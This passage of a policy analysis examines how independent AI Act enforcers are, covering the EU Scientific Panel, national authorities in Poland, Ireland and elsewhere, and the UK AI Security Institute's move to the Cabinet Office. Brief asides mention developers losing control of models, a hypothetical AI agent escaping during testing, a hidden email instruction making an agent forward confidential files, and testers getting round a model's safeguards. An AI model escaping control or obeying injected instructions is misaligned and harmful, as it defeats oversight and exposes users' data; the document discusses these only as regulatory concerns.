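The Scientific Panel is the AI Act's main protection against an Office that prefers not to act. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They also may not work for an AI developer.

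The panel's main weapon is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to need stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out what the members can do:

| What members want | What they need | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| To issue an alert about a model | A majority, or 31 of 60 | The Office must decide within two weeks whether to take measures, and may close the alert |
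| To see a developer's documents | A request from a member appointed to lead the task, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 | The Office must decide within two weeks, and must give reasons if it refuses |
| To question companies and others at a hearing | A request from three members, which the chair may then pass to the secretariat | The secretariat publishes who took part and what they concluded |

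The panel can therefore force the Office to make a decision but cannot dictate what it decides. Nor can the panel open an investigation, order a test or fine anyone. The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. The rules don't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it would be awkward to ignore a warning from most of 60 well-known experts, particularly if the model later caused harm.

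The panel also depends on the Office in practical ways. The Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The Commission formally appoints the chair and can appoint the member who leads each task. It pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so an expert who prepares an unwelcome alert is not paid for that work. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless that would disclose trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". A government could stretch that phrase to cover a European company it favours.

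The panel was not in place to issue alerts for most of the year in which the Commission most needed them. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them, and the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But the panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months. Applications closed in mid-September 2025, and the Commission then took more than eight months to choose the members. It had to balance nationality, gender and expertise across 60 places, which may be enough to explain the delay.

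On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor new models, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen described the Office's first requests on that occasion.

### When a tariff threat stops enforcement

In a March 2026 paper, Bruegel asked whether an independent agency should take over from the Commission the enforcement of the AI Act, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the most powerful technology firms may treat competitors and users. Bruegel was concerned more with trade than with promotion. It noted that the Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 under American pressure. In 2024 the Commission also dropped a requirement that would have favoured European cloud providers, after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of government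 contracts.

Bruegel explains the problem with a simple game. The EU decides whether to enforce a rule against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose tariffs. Suppose enforcement is worth 4 to the EU, because it makes the market work better, and costs the United States 2. A trade war costs the EU 6 and the United States 3. The results are then:

| | United States imposes tariffs | United States does not |
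|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −5 | EU 4, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −6, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

If each side does what is best for itself, the EU enforces, because enforcing leaves it 4 better off whatever the United States does. The United States imposes no tariffs, because they would leave it 3 worse off whether or not the EU enforces. The EU ends up with 4.

A threat changes this if the EU believes it. Suppose the United States commits itself to tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even though they would hurt Americans too. The Commission now gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives way. The threat works because the tariffs would hurt the EU more than enforcement would help it. If the tariffs lowered the EU's payoff by only 3, the Commission would enforce and still come out 1 ahead.

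The Commission may do better to give way even if tariffs aren't certain. Bruegel's version leaves out probabilities. If we add a chance *p* of tariffs, enforcement is worth 4 − 6*p* to the EU on average, so the Commission does better to give way once *p* is above two-thirds.

If an independent agency enforces the rule and the Commission cannot stop it, the bottom row of the table disappears. The United States gets −2 without tariffs and −5 with them, and no threat can get it back to 0. Bruegel therefore expects the threat to lose its value. Its example is Ofcom, which began investigating the social network X in January 2026. The US State Department threatened retaliation, but British ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations and so had nothing to concede.

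If the United States retaliates despite the agency's independence, however, the EU gets −2, whereas it would have got 0 if the Commission had given way. Bruegel thinks Washington could not keep this up for long, because it would be choosing its own worst result. But an American president might accept the loss to frighten other countries or please voters at home. Suppose the chance of tariffs is 90 per cent with the Commission in charge. If independence cuts it to 30 per cent, enforcement is worth 2.2 on average and the agency is a clear improvement. If the chance stays at 90 per cent, enforcement is worth −1.4 on average, and the EU would have been better off giving way.

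Washington might also retaliate in the hope that European politicians will change the law. An agency applies laws but does not write them, so it cannot block amendments and could not have stopped the Omnibus. If pressure no longer works on enforcement, it may move to legislation, though the public can at least see a law change.

The game has to be interpreted differently when the pressure comes from the Commission's own promotion programmes. Suppose enforcing a rule against a European developer is worth 4 to the public but would set back the Commission's industrial plans by 5. The Commission would leave the developer alone even if nobody threatened it. An independent agency would enforce the rule, and its advantage wouldn't depend on how a foreign government reacts. Whether that is better for Europe depends on what the setback consists of. The agency is right to ignore it if it is mostly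 an embarrassing announcement, but if it is thousands of jobs, defenders of the joint model would object that somebody ought to weigh them.

### The Meroni doctrine

EU law limits how much power the Commission could give such an agency. In the 1958 Meroni case, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's predecessor could not delegate broad policy choices to outside bodies. Under this doctrine, an EU agency may carry out technical tasks that the law defines closely but may not make policy.

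The court has since relaxed the doctrine. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to the European Securities and Markets Authority's powers over short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It held that an agency may use some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can review the result. A decade later the EU created an anti-money-laundering authority, which will directly supervise 40 large financial groups and can fine them.

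An agency overseeing AI could probably request documents, test models and check whether a developer did what the law requires. It could perhaps set fines, if the law said clearly how to calculate them. Its legal authority would be weaker for deciding which models count as a systemic risk, or whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 per cent chance that an AI agent will escape during a test. The agency can check the estimate, but if the law doesn't say what chance is acceptable, deciding that 1 per cent is too high looks more like making policy.

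Bruegel considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the DMA because the Act works mainly like a product safety law, under which the regulator checks products against standards. But Bruegel concedes that the duty to reduce systemic risks involves some judgement. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases depend on that duty, so the legal risk may be higher than Bruegel assumed.

### Why Bruegel would wait for the AI Act

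Bruegel recommends an agency for the DSA only. The DSA attracts the most political pressure because it affects online speech, and Republicans in Congress have called it censorship. Its text is also unlikely to change soon, and the Commission is filling in the details through guidance, which leaves less discretion to delegate. The new agency would investigate the largest platforms and fine them, while the Commission would keep the power to decide which platforms the DSA's rules for the largest platforms cover. Bruegel estimates the agency would need 200 to 250 staff for 21 platforms and search engines, scaling from the anti-money-laundering authority's roughly 400 staff for 40 financial groups. Setting it up would probably take three to four years.

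Bruegel thinks the drawbacks of separation would be too great for the DMA, because the law overlaps with competition policy. The Commission would lose the benefit of handling both together, and two bodies might punish a company twice for the same conduct.

Bruegel objects to an agency for the AI Act because the law is still changing too fast. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules on general-purpose models, and legislators added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission then proposed the Omnibus before the Act had fully taken effect. Bruegel argues that while the law keeps changing, the Commission needs in-house experts to help draft it, and an agency would take them away. This is a narrower defence of the joint model, since it concerns the expertise needed to write laws and not the promotion of AI.

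Enforcement since August has partly strengthened that argument. The dispute over the research exemption suggests that legislators may soon have to amend the Act again, and the officials who questioned OpenAI and Anthropic will know best what to change. But they could give that advice from an agency too. The EU's financial agencies already substantially influence technical standards, although Bruegel warns that a separate agency can be sidelined when the Commission drafts a law.

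Other developments since August weaken Bruegel's case for waiting. Bruegel ranked the AI Act below the DSA partly because the DSA was under more political pressure. That difference could shrink quickly, because the Commission may now be about to open proceedings against two of America's most valuable AI companies. Waiting for the law to settle could also take a very long time, since AI will probably keep changing faster than legislators can follow. The Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether the EU needs an agency. If the Commission finds that it does, and the agency takes as long to build as Bruegel expects a DSA agency to take, it would be unlikely to open before 2032.

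In the meantime, the Commission could divide the Office internally. It created the Office by its own decision and said then that it might revise that decision once the Act had passed. A revision could give the oversight units their own head and budget, and bar anyone who has worked with a developer on promotion from cases against that developer. This needs no new legislation and raises no problem under Meroni. However, the Commission could reverse it just as easily. The commissioner who presents a case for a fine would also still be responsible for making European AI grow.

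## Whether legal independence holds in practice for national AI Act authorities

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but member states enforce most of the others. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system or an employer screens applicants with AI, a national market surveillance authority checks whether the product is legal. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose fines. The Act requires all 27 governments to make these authorities independent, but they have implemented this requirement in very different ways.

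### What Article 70 requires

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, national authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money and infrastructure, and enough permanently available staff with a deep understanding of AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 70*, which gives the text as of July 2026, shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change these duties and amended only a paragraph on advice to businesses.

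The phrase about independence comes from EU product safety law, under which the body that inspects toys or machinery may be part of a ministry. Data protection authorities have much stronger guarantees under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

| | GDPR, Articles 52 and 53 | AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Complete independence" | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
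| Instructions | Members may neither seek nor take them | No explicit rule |
| Staff | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members | Enough staff with the right expertise |
| Money | Adequate resources and a separate, public annual budget | Adequate resources, which the government reviews every year |
| Dismissal of members | Only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post | No rule |

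The Court of Justice has interpreted "complete independence" strictly, in cases about an older privacy law that used the same words. In 2010 it ruled against Germany, where state governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised companies' use of data. The court held that these authorities must be free of any outside influence, direct or indirect, rejecting Germany's argument that they only needed to be independent of the companies they supervised. Even the risk of political influence was too much, because an authority might try to guess what its government wanted. The court was also concerned that a state government might favour companies that mattered to the local economy, the same conflict that arises when a ministry promotes AI.

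Austria lost a similar case in 2012. Nobody could lawfully give instructions to its data protection commission, but the official who ran the commission's daily business was a civil servant under the government's supervision. The commission's staff worked for the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor could demand information about its work at any time. The court accepted that an authority's budget may be part of a ministry's, as long as the arrangements for its staff and equipment don't compromise its independence.

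Article 70 has none of the GDPR's detailed rules on independence, so it probably allows a government to put its AI authority inside an economy ministry. A court might decide that "independently" forbids a minister from dictating the result of a particular case, but it would find it much harder to derive a right to separate staff or a protected chair from that word.

Article 74(8) sets a higher standard for high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. Governments must assign oversight in these areas to either a data protection authority or another body that meets the strict independence conditions in EU law on police data. The state uses many of these systems, so ministers have an extra reason to interfere.

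The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of data, has long favoured the stricter model. It supported the Commission in the cases against Germany and Austria, and in 2021 it joined the national data protection authorities in recommending that governments put those authorities in charge of supervising AI. Lawmakers left the choice to each government and made the Supervisor responsible only for AI in the EU's own institutions.

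### Which bodies governments have chosen

EU governments had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced any, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans. Public bodies were arguing over who would get the powers, bills were moving slowly through parliaments, and elections had interrupted the work in some countries.

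*Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), Jan Króliński's policy brief for the Berlin think tank interface, reports that by early 2026 nine countries had formally designated their authorities, ten had made proposals and eight had announced nothing. Poland, which had only a draft law at the time, has since passed it, so at least ten countries have now designated authorities. Others may have followed, but in August B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor.

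A country with several authorities must make one of them the contact point for the public and the EU. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a contact point for only eight countries, and the choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still provisional. The table adds Germany and Poland, which were not yet on that list.

| Type of body | Country and leading authority |
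|---|---|
| Minister | Ireland: Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Telecoms or market regulator | Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia: communications regulators; Latvia: consumer protection centre; Germany: Federal Network Agency |
| Data protection authority | Luxembourg: National Commission for Data Protection |
| Security agency | Italy: National Cybersecurity Agency |
| New body | Spain: AI supervision agency; Poland: Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence |

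Of the 19 countries that had chosen or proposed authorities by early 2026, 17 divided AI Act enforcement among several regulators. France planned to use 14, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and Sweden 11. Only Lithuania and Poland chose a single authority.

When a country divides enforcement among several authorities, some can be more independent than others. A central bank that supervises AI in lending may have been protected from ministers for decades, while the office that checks AI in machinery is part of a ministry. A government that wanted to shield a domestic product would only have to influence the body responsible for it. But to weaken enforcement across the whole economy, it would have to influence many bodies, instead of just one if a single authority did all the work.

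### Poland's independent commission with ministry staff

Poland originally planned something close to a separate regulator. In the digital ministry's September 2025 draft, a commission would decide cases and a Bureau with its own legal personality would do the daily work. The Bureau would have 100 staff by 2027, and the plan would cost 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years.

The digital ministry gave two main reasons for this design. It would secure the independence that Article 70 requires, and it would gather Poland's few AI specialists in one place. If every regulator had to build its own AI team, the ministry argued, the regulators would bid against each other for the same people.

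The finance ministry replied that the AI Act doesn't oblige anyone to create a new agency. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry and later proposed putting the commission inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then sent the government's Standing Committee two versions of the bill, one with the Bureau and one without. The committee approved the version without it on 12 February 2026. That version kept the commission, but its staff would be a unit of the digital ministry. The planned workforce fell to 70 and the ten-year cost to about 278 million złoty (€65 million).

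Most of the saving seems to have come from hiring fewer people rather than from giving up independence. The Bureau would have cost 43.6 million złoty a year for 100 staff, or 436,000 each. The ministry unit was to cost about 27 million a year for 70 staff, or roughly 386,000 each. At the Bureau's rate, a separate body of 70 would have cost about 30.5 million a year, only 3.5 million (about €800,000) more than the ministry unit. The true difference is probably somewhat larger, because even a small agency needs its own payroll, computers and offices.

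A late change weakened the commission further. The January draft gave the chair sole authority over personnel matters in the ministry unit, but by late February that authority had passed to the ministry's director general, who only had to cooperate with the chair. Króliński (2026) writes in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the ministry runs the staff, budget and infrastructure of a body meant to oversee the ministry's own policy area.

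The lower house passed the bill in June, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). The Senat (2026), the upper house, adopted 25 amendments, and the president signed the act in July. Most of the act took effect on 11 August, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026).

### What became law in Poland

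The final act protects the chair well. An early draft would have let the prime minister choose the chair from a shortlist, according to the Polish Chamber of Commerce's *opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (KIG, 2024). Under the act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), the lower house appoints the chair for five years with the upper house's consent. Parliament can't dismiss the chair early over a policy disagreement, only on listed grounds such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a conflict of interest.

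The commission has six other members. The chair appoints two deputies after an open competition, and the competition authority, financial supervisor, broadcasting council and telecoms regulator each name one member. Ministers' representatives may attend meetings but not vote. The four outside members could stop a chair who was too close to the ministry, but only if they attend. Five members are enough for a decision, so if two of the four stay away, the chair and the deputies have a majority. The outside members are also not paid for this work.

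The staff have weaker protection than the chair. The act declares ministry employees independent when they act for the commission. They may not issue its formal decisions, but they carry out its inspections and would normally gather its evidence. If an inspector discovers that a chatbot the digital ministry paid for breaks the transparency rules, the commission can act on a full report, but it can do little about a problem the inspector mentions only vaguely or leaves out. That inspector works for a ministry whose director general handles personnel matters. The European Court of Auditors found a similar gap at the ECB, where supervisory staff depended on the Executive Board for promotion.

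This arrangement closely resembles the Austrian one that the Court of Justice rejected in 2012, so it would probably be unlawful for a data protection authority, but it is probably lawful under Article 70. However, the Polish commission is the country's only market surveillance authority, and it covers police uses of AI, though not national security. It must meet the stricter standard of Article 74(8) for police uses, and its reliance on ministry staff could be challenged. Poland could reduce the legal risk by giving police cases to its data protection authority, which currently has no seat on the commission.

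The act also limits the commission's funding by capping the public spending that results from the law at 9.3 million złoty in 2026 and 23.7 million in 2027, rising to 29.7 million in 2035. The caps total about 248 million over ten years, 45 per cent less than the September 2025 plan, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs. The digital minister monitors the cap, and the chair must make cuts if spending is at risk of exceeding it. In the commission's favour, the chair formally determines what resources Article 70 requires, and the minister must act if they are missing.

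A staff shortage could lead directly to lenient decisions. Companies can pay 150 złoty for a binding opinion on how the law applies to them. A firm that ranks job applicants, for example, could ask the commission to confirm that its product isn't high-risk. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 if the case is especially complicated. If it misses the deadline, the firm's own view counts as the commission's opinion. The commission can usually correct a mistaken opinion later, but it can't penalise the firm for having followed it in the meantime. If the ministry left the unit short of lawyers, more firms' interpretations of the law would take effect by default, even without an order from a minister.

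The act also gives the commission promotional work. In February 2025, the technology industry chamber PIIT argued in its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2025) that the draft was so clearly about supervision that its title should be changed to reflect this, since only one provision mentioned support for AI development. Under the final act, the commission must support innovation and competitiveness, run sandboxes, propose legislation to the digital minister and publish examples of good practice every year. Some of this could help compliance, but the commission now has the mixture of tasks that Biber warns about, quite apart from its ties to the ministry.

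### The first chair

Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy department director at the digital ministry, was the only candidate for chair a few days before the nomination deadline. The lower house elected Krzypkowska on 18 September 2026 by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. The upper house then had to consent, though under the act its silence for a month would count as consent.

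Krzypkowska clearly knows the subject. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), she ran the ministry's research and innovation department and co-wrote the country's AI development policy. She was also responsible for Poland's national language model, PLLuM, and for building two AI factories, and previously worked at Microsoft. It would be hard to find someone in Poland with this much relevant experience who had never promoted AI.

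Civil society groups questioned Krzypkowska at a public hearing in the upper house, partly about the regulator's independence. In her opening address, she said that safety and innovation aren't a zero-sum game, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She made sandboxes a priority and called Polish models such as PLLuM a national asset that the country must look after. She also argued that a regulator who has never seen how a customer puts a system into use can't check it properly. Defenders of the joint model make the same argument from expertise.

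The commission might have to investigate a public service built on PLLuM, and Krzypkowska, as chair, would then be judging a project she used to manage. None of this shows that she would treat a Polish product leniently. The act has a procedure for standing aside in cases to which the chair is a party, but it doesn't expressly mention a chair's former projects. The commission could address this in its own rules of procedure by having a deputy preside over such cases.

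Poland shows why a measure of legal independence can mislead. The rules for appointing and dismissing the chair would score well on an index like Gilardi's. The weak points are personnel decisions, staffing levels and the first chair's previous career.

### Ireland's enterprise minister and its AI office

Ireland instead gave enforcement to 13 existing bodies in September 2025 and announced a new National AI Office to coordinate them, which it planned to open by August 2026. The office would deal with the EU, lend technical experts to the 13 authorities and host a regulatory sandbox, but it would have no market surveillance powers.

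In April 2026 the Commission still listed the enterprise minister as Ireland's contact point. Article 70 requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority, so a politician whose job is to attract investment and create jobs is legally an authority that must supervise companies without bias. Article 70 does not clearly forbid this.

An office that only coordinates may still need protection, even though it can't fine anyone or let anyone off. If most of the 13 authorities lack AI specialists, they will depend on the office's experts to tell them whether a product is dangerous. Suppose the communications regulator wants to test a chatbot made by one of Dublin's largest employers. If the enterprise department controlled the office's staff and budget, it could delay the test by assigning the experts to other work, and the regulator's legal independence would do little to prevent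 this. A parliamentary committee has asked for an independent AI office, which would address this risk.

The government could justify housing the office in the department at first by saying that a small country can't afford another agency and that the department already knows the companies. Neither point justifies letting the department decide which tests the experts do. Ireland could guarantee each authority a fixed share of the experts' time, or let the 13 authorities appoint the office's head together.

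Ireland's experience with privacy also suggests that independence from ministers isn't enough to ensure strong enforcement. Its Data Protection Commission has the GDPR's full guarantees of independence and supervises many of the largest American technology firms, because they have their European headquarters in Dublin. But in 2021 the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. In 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion, after other countries' authorities had insisted on a fine. An authority can be slow or cautious without any minister's involvement, and pressure from its counterparts abroad can partly make up for that.

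### Germany, Italy and Spain

Germany chose only two market surveillance authorities. The government's draft law gave most of the work to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy and falls within the economy ministry's portfolio, and left AI in finance to the financial supervisor. For policing, migration and justice, the draft placed a fully independent chamber inside the Network Agency. The drafters evidently thought the agency's ordinary structure met the general independence requirement in Article 70 but not the stricter one in Article 74(8) for these areas.

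Italy separates AI promotion from most AI supervision but keeps both close to the government. Its 2025 AI law makes the Agency for Digital Italy responsible for promoting AI and the National Cybersecurity Agency responsible for inspections and penalties. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the cybersecurity agency's head, so the separation would not stop a prime minister who wanted to protect an Italian company. The separation is also incomplete, because the digital agency approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems and the cybersecurity agency promotes AI in cybersecurity.

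Spain created its AI supervision agency in 2023, long before most countries had chosen an authority. The agency is autonomous but attached to the digital ministry, and it shares enforcement with six other bodies, including the data protection authority and the central bank. It had about 30 staff in mid-2025, according to interface, fewer than half the 70 that Poland plans for its ministry unit. If those plans hold, Poland's unit will be larger than Spain's agency but less separate from its ministry. A government choosing between the two models would want to know how many of the Polish staff will work on inspections and how many on sandboxes and education.

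### What early enforcement can show

There is very little enforcement to study. The Polish commission gained its powers to inspect and fine only in late October 2026, and Rzeczpospolita expected it to start work in November (*Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm*, 2026). Across the EU, the main duties on high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so until then authorities will mostly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

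The first cases will probably be better evidence of competence than of independence. Krzypkowska wanted the first inspections to cover systems that judge employees' emotions, apps that digitally undress people and tools that create images of child sexual abuse. Hardly any minister would defend such seriously harmful products, so even an authority controlled by its government could pursue them vigorously. A case against a system that the government had paid for would be better evidence of independence.

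It is also hard to tell why a country is late to designate an authority. Delay may suit a government that wants to spare its companies, since the country can't enforce the rules without an authority. But France's delay reportedly came from a dispute over which bodies should get the powers, and Luxembourg had sent its bill to parliament months before the deadline. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to designate an authority, and such a case would reveal more about the reasons.

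Official reports will fill some of the gaps. Every two years, governments must tell the European Commission what money and staff their authorities have and whether these are adequate. They don't have to report whether ministers intervened in cases or who decided inspectors' promotions. The chair of Poland's AI commission must also send parliament a report each March on inspections, decisions, opinions and spending. That report would be much more useful if it separated the opinions the Polish commission wrote from those companies obtained by default because it missed a deadline.

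The AI Act will eventually make a better test possible, because companies sell the same products in many countries. Suppose a French firm sells recruitment software in France and nine other member states, and candidates in all ten complain that it rejects older applicants. Researchers could compare how quickly each authority opened a case and what it demanded of the firm. If the French authority was slower or milder than the other nine, and authorities elsewhere were also easier on their own countries' products, the promotion of domestic industry would be a likely cause. Researchers could then check whether the gap was smaller where the authority had its own staff and budget.

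Even this comparison would need care. The authority in a company's home country often has better access to its engineers and documents, so it might have good reasons for a milder conclusion. As with competition authorities, the general quality of a country's institutions could explain some of the difference. A firm could also fix its product everywhere after the first authority complained, so the others would have no reason to act.

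## Whether the choice of department matters for the UK AI Security Institute

The EU's AI Act at least requires Poland's commission and Ireland's 13 authorities to be impartial, but no law requires this of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers have founded, renamed and moved it by announcement, so its independence depends on how they choose to treat it. They moved it from one department to another in July 2026, and the months since offer some early evidence on whether it matters which department it belongs to.

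### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The Taskforce researched the safety of advanced AI, but it also looked for uses of AI in the public sector and worked to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. In November 2023 ministers divided this work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the safety research went to the new institute and the department kept the rest. AISI therefore began with some functional separation from promotion, although the same secretary of state was in charge of both.

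The founding paper limited AISI to testing models and doing research. AISI would not be a regulator, decide whether a developer could release a model, or declare any system safe. But ministers expected it to help promote AI indirectly, because more people in Britain would adopt AI if it were safer. They still describe it this way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI works with security experts to ensure that AI delivers on its potential for growth, while helping companies manage the risks.

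Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" in February 2025. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

### Who controls AISI

AISI is part of a government department and has no statute or separate legal status, so ministers can direct its work much as they direct the work of other civil servants. On an index of formal independence like Gilardi's, it would score close to 0.

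The government also chooses the institute's leaders. In 2023 it kept Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the Taskforce, as the institute's chair. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister jointly announced that Jade Leung would become vice-chair. No law gives these leaders a fixed term or limits ministers' grounds for dismissing them.

The Treasury decides AISI's funding. In 2023 the government promised to continue the Taskforce's level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million. The same package gave £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, and created a biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI tests both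 companies' models, so a chancellor who wanted to keep those credits would have a reason to dislike a damaging report on either company, whichever department AISI belonged to.

It is less clear who approves AISI's publications. In AISI's founding paper, the government promised that the institute would share its findings where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but did not say who would decide what was appropriate. The government's fact sheet on the 2026 move does not mention publications. Without a public rule, outsiders cannot tell whether a report is unpublished because it is too dangerous, unfinished or inconvenient.

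### What the move changed

| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office |
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the same department | Narayan, who now attends cabinet and works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department |
| Promotion in the same department | AI strategy, public-sector adoption, and support for science and innovation | AI strategy and public-sector adoption |
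| Jade Leung's posts | Prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, until the end of September | AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |

The clearest change is that the officials who help innovative firms start and grow have moved to the business department, so AISI no longer shares a department with them. But Narayan is a minister in both departments and so still has a stake in AISI's work and in theirs.

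The centre of government also promotes AI. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, a new AI Taskforce is to lead AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Despite its name, it is not a revival of the 2023 Taskforce. Leung's two new posts link the new Taskforce to AISI. This overlap is narrower than the previous one, because Leung gave up both full-time jobs and now advises the Taskforce on security, not on AI in general. In November 2026 Burnham also announced that he will chair a cabinet committee on AI, covering both its opportunities and its safety.

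The move may have replaced one conflict of interest with another. The technology department wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, whereas the Cabinet Office wants civil servants to use AI. Suppose the Cabinet Office plans to buy an AI agent for 100,000 officials, and AISI finds that a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent forward confidential files. The Cabinet Office would have good reason to want to know this before the purchase, because a leak would harm it. If it had already announced the roll-out, it might prefer to fix the problem quietly, even though hospitals and companies use the same agent. A department that buys AI therefore has a stronger reason to want honest tests than one seeking AI investment, but not necessarily to want the results published.

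AISI's new position also makes it more dependent on who is prime minister. Ball notes that Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, focused on growth and believed that growth would depend partly on AI. Burnham has warned publicly that AI could escape human control. If AISI had been in the Cabinet Office under Starmer, he might have been less receptive to it than Burnham, and the next prime minister could change its standing again without moving it to another department.

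### Why the government did it, and what critics say

The government did not present AISI's move to the Cabinet Office as a way to make it more independent. In its fact sheet, the government said that technology is the foundation of all future industry and public services, not a sector of its own, so the technology department's work should go to the departments where it can have the most effect. The centre of government would concentrate on the prime minister's priorities. The fact sheet lists AISI, a safety body, among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office to deliver a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI, so by this account the move was partly meant to help adoption.

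The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reorganisation a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the old technology department could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's own digital services. Now the AI minister has responsibilities in two departments, and the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator, belongs to a third. Dunlop also doubted that a central position would speed up adoption, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and the technology department had only recently recovered from the disruption of being set up in 2023.

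Dunlop's objections concern focus and coordination, not independence. They fit the joint model better than the case for separation, since Dunlop would have kept AISI in a department that also promoted AI. They still matter for oversight, because testers waiting for new managers and computer systems have less time to test. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that some parts of the old department had not yet been reassigned. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

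### Signs of influence on AISI

The clearest case of a minister changing AISI's work came before the move. In 2023 AISI planned to test for misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control and harm to society, which included discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy. Ten days after announcing the institute's new name, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department would deal with. He had also set up a team in AISI to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

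Promotion may have played some part in this. Bias is a common complaint about the everyday products that ministers want businesses to adopt, such as software that ranks job applicants, and repeated findings of bias by a government tester could slow sales. But Kyle's stated reason was that the public expected such a body to work on serious security risks. A small institute may well do better with fewer subjects, too. The new priorities could also harm developers, since a finding that a model helps people build chemical weapons would hurt its developer more than a finding of bias.

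The episode is therefore weak evidence that promotion changed AISI's agenda. It is strong evidence that a minister could change the agenda, since Kyle needed neither Parliament's approval nor a change in the law. EU law would forbid a minister from giving even a sensible instruction of this kind to a data protection authority.

AISI has also reported problems with models from companies the government wants to work with. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange in June 2026 in which a minister confirmed that AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A peer pointed out that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. This is weak evidence against the idea that AISI only produces good news, because a developer that lets AISI attack its safeguards expects it to find weaknesses and benefits from learning about them. A harder test would be a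 finding that the developer disputed and wanted to keep private. The exchange also took place four months before the Treasury announced Anthropic's credits for the biosecurity laboratory.

### Signs of AISI's influence on ministers

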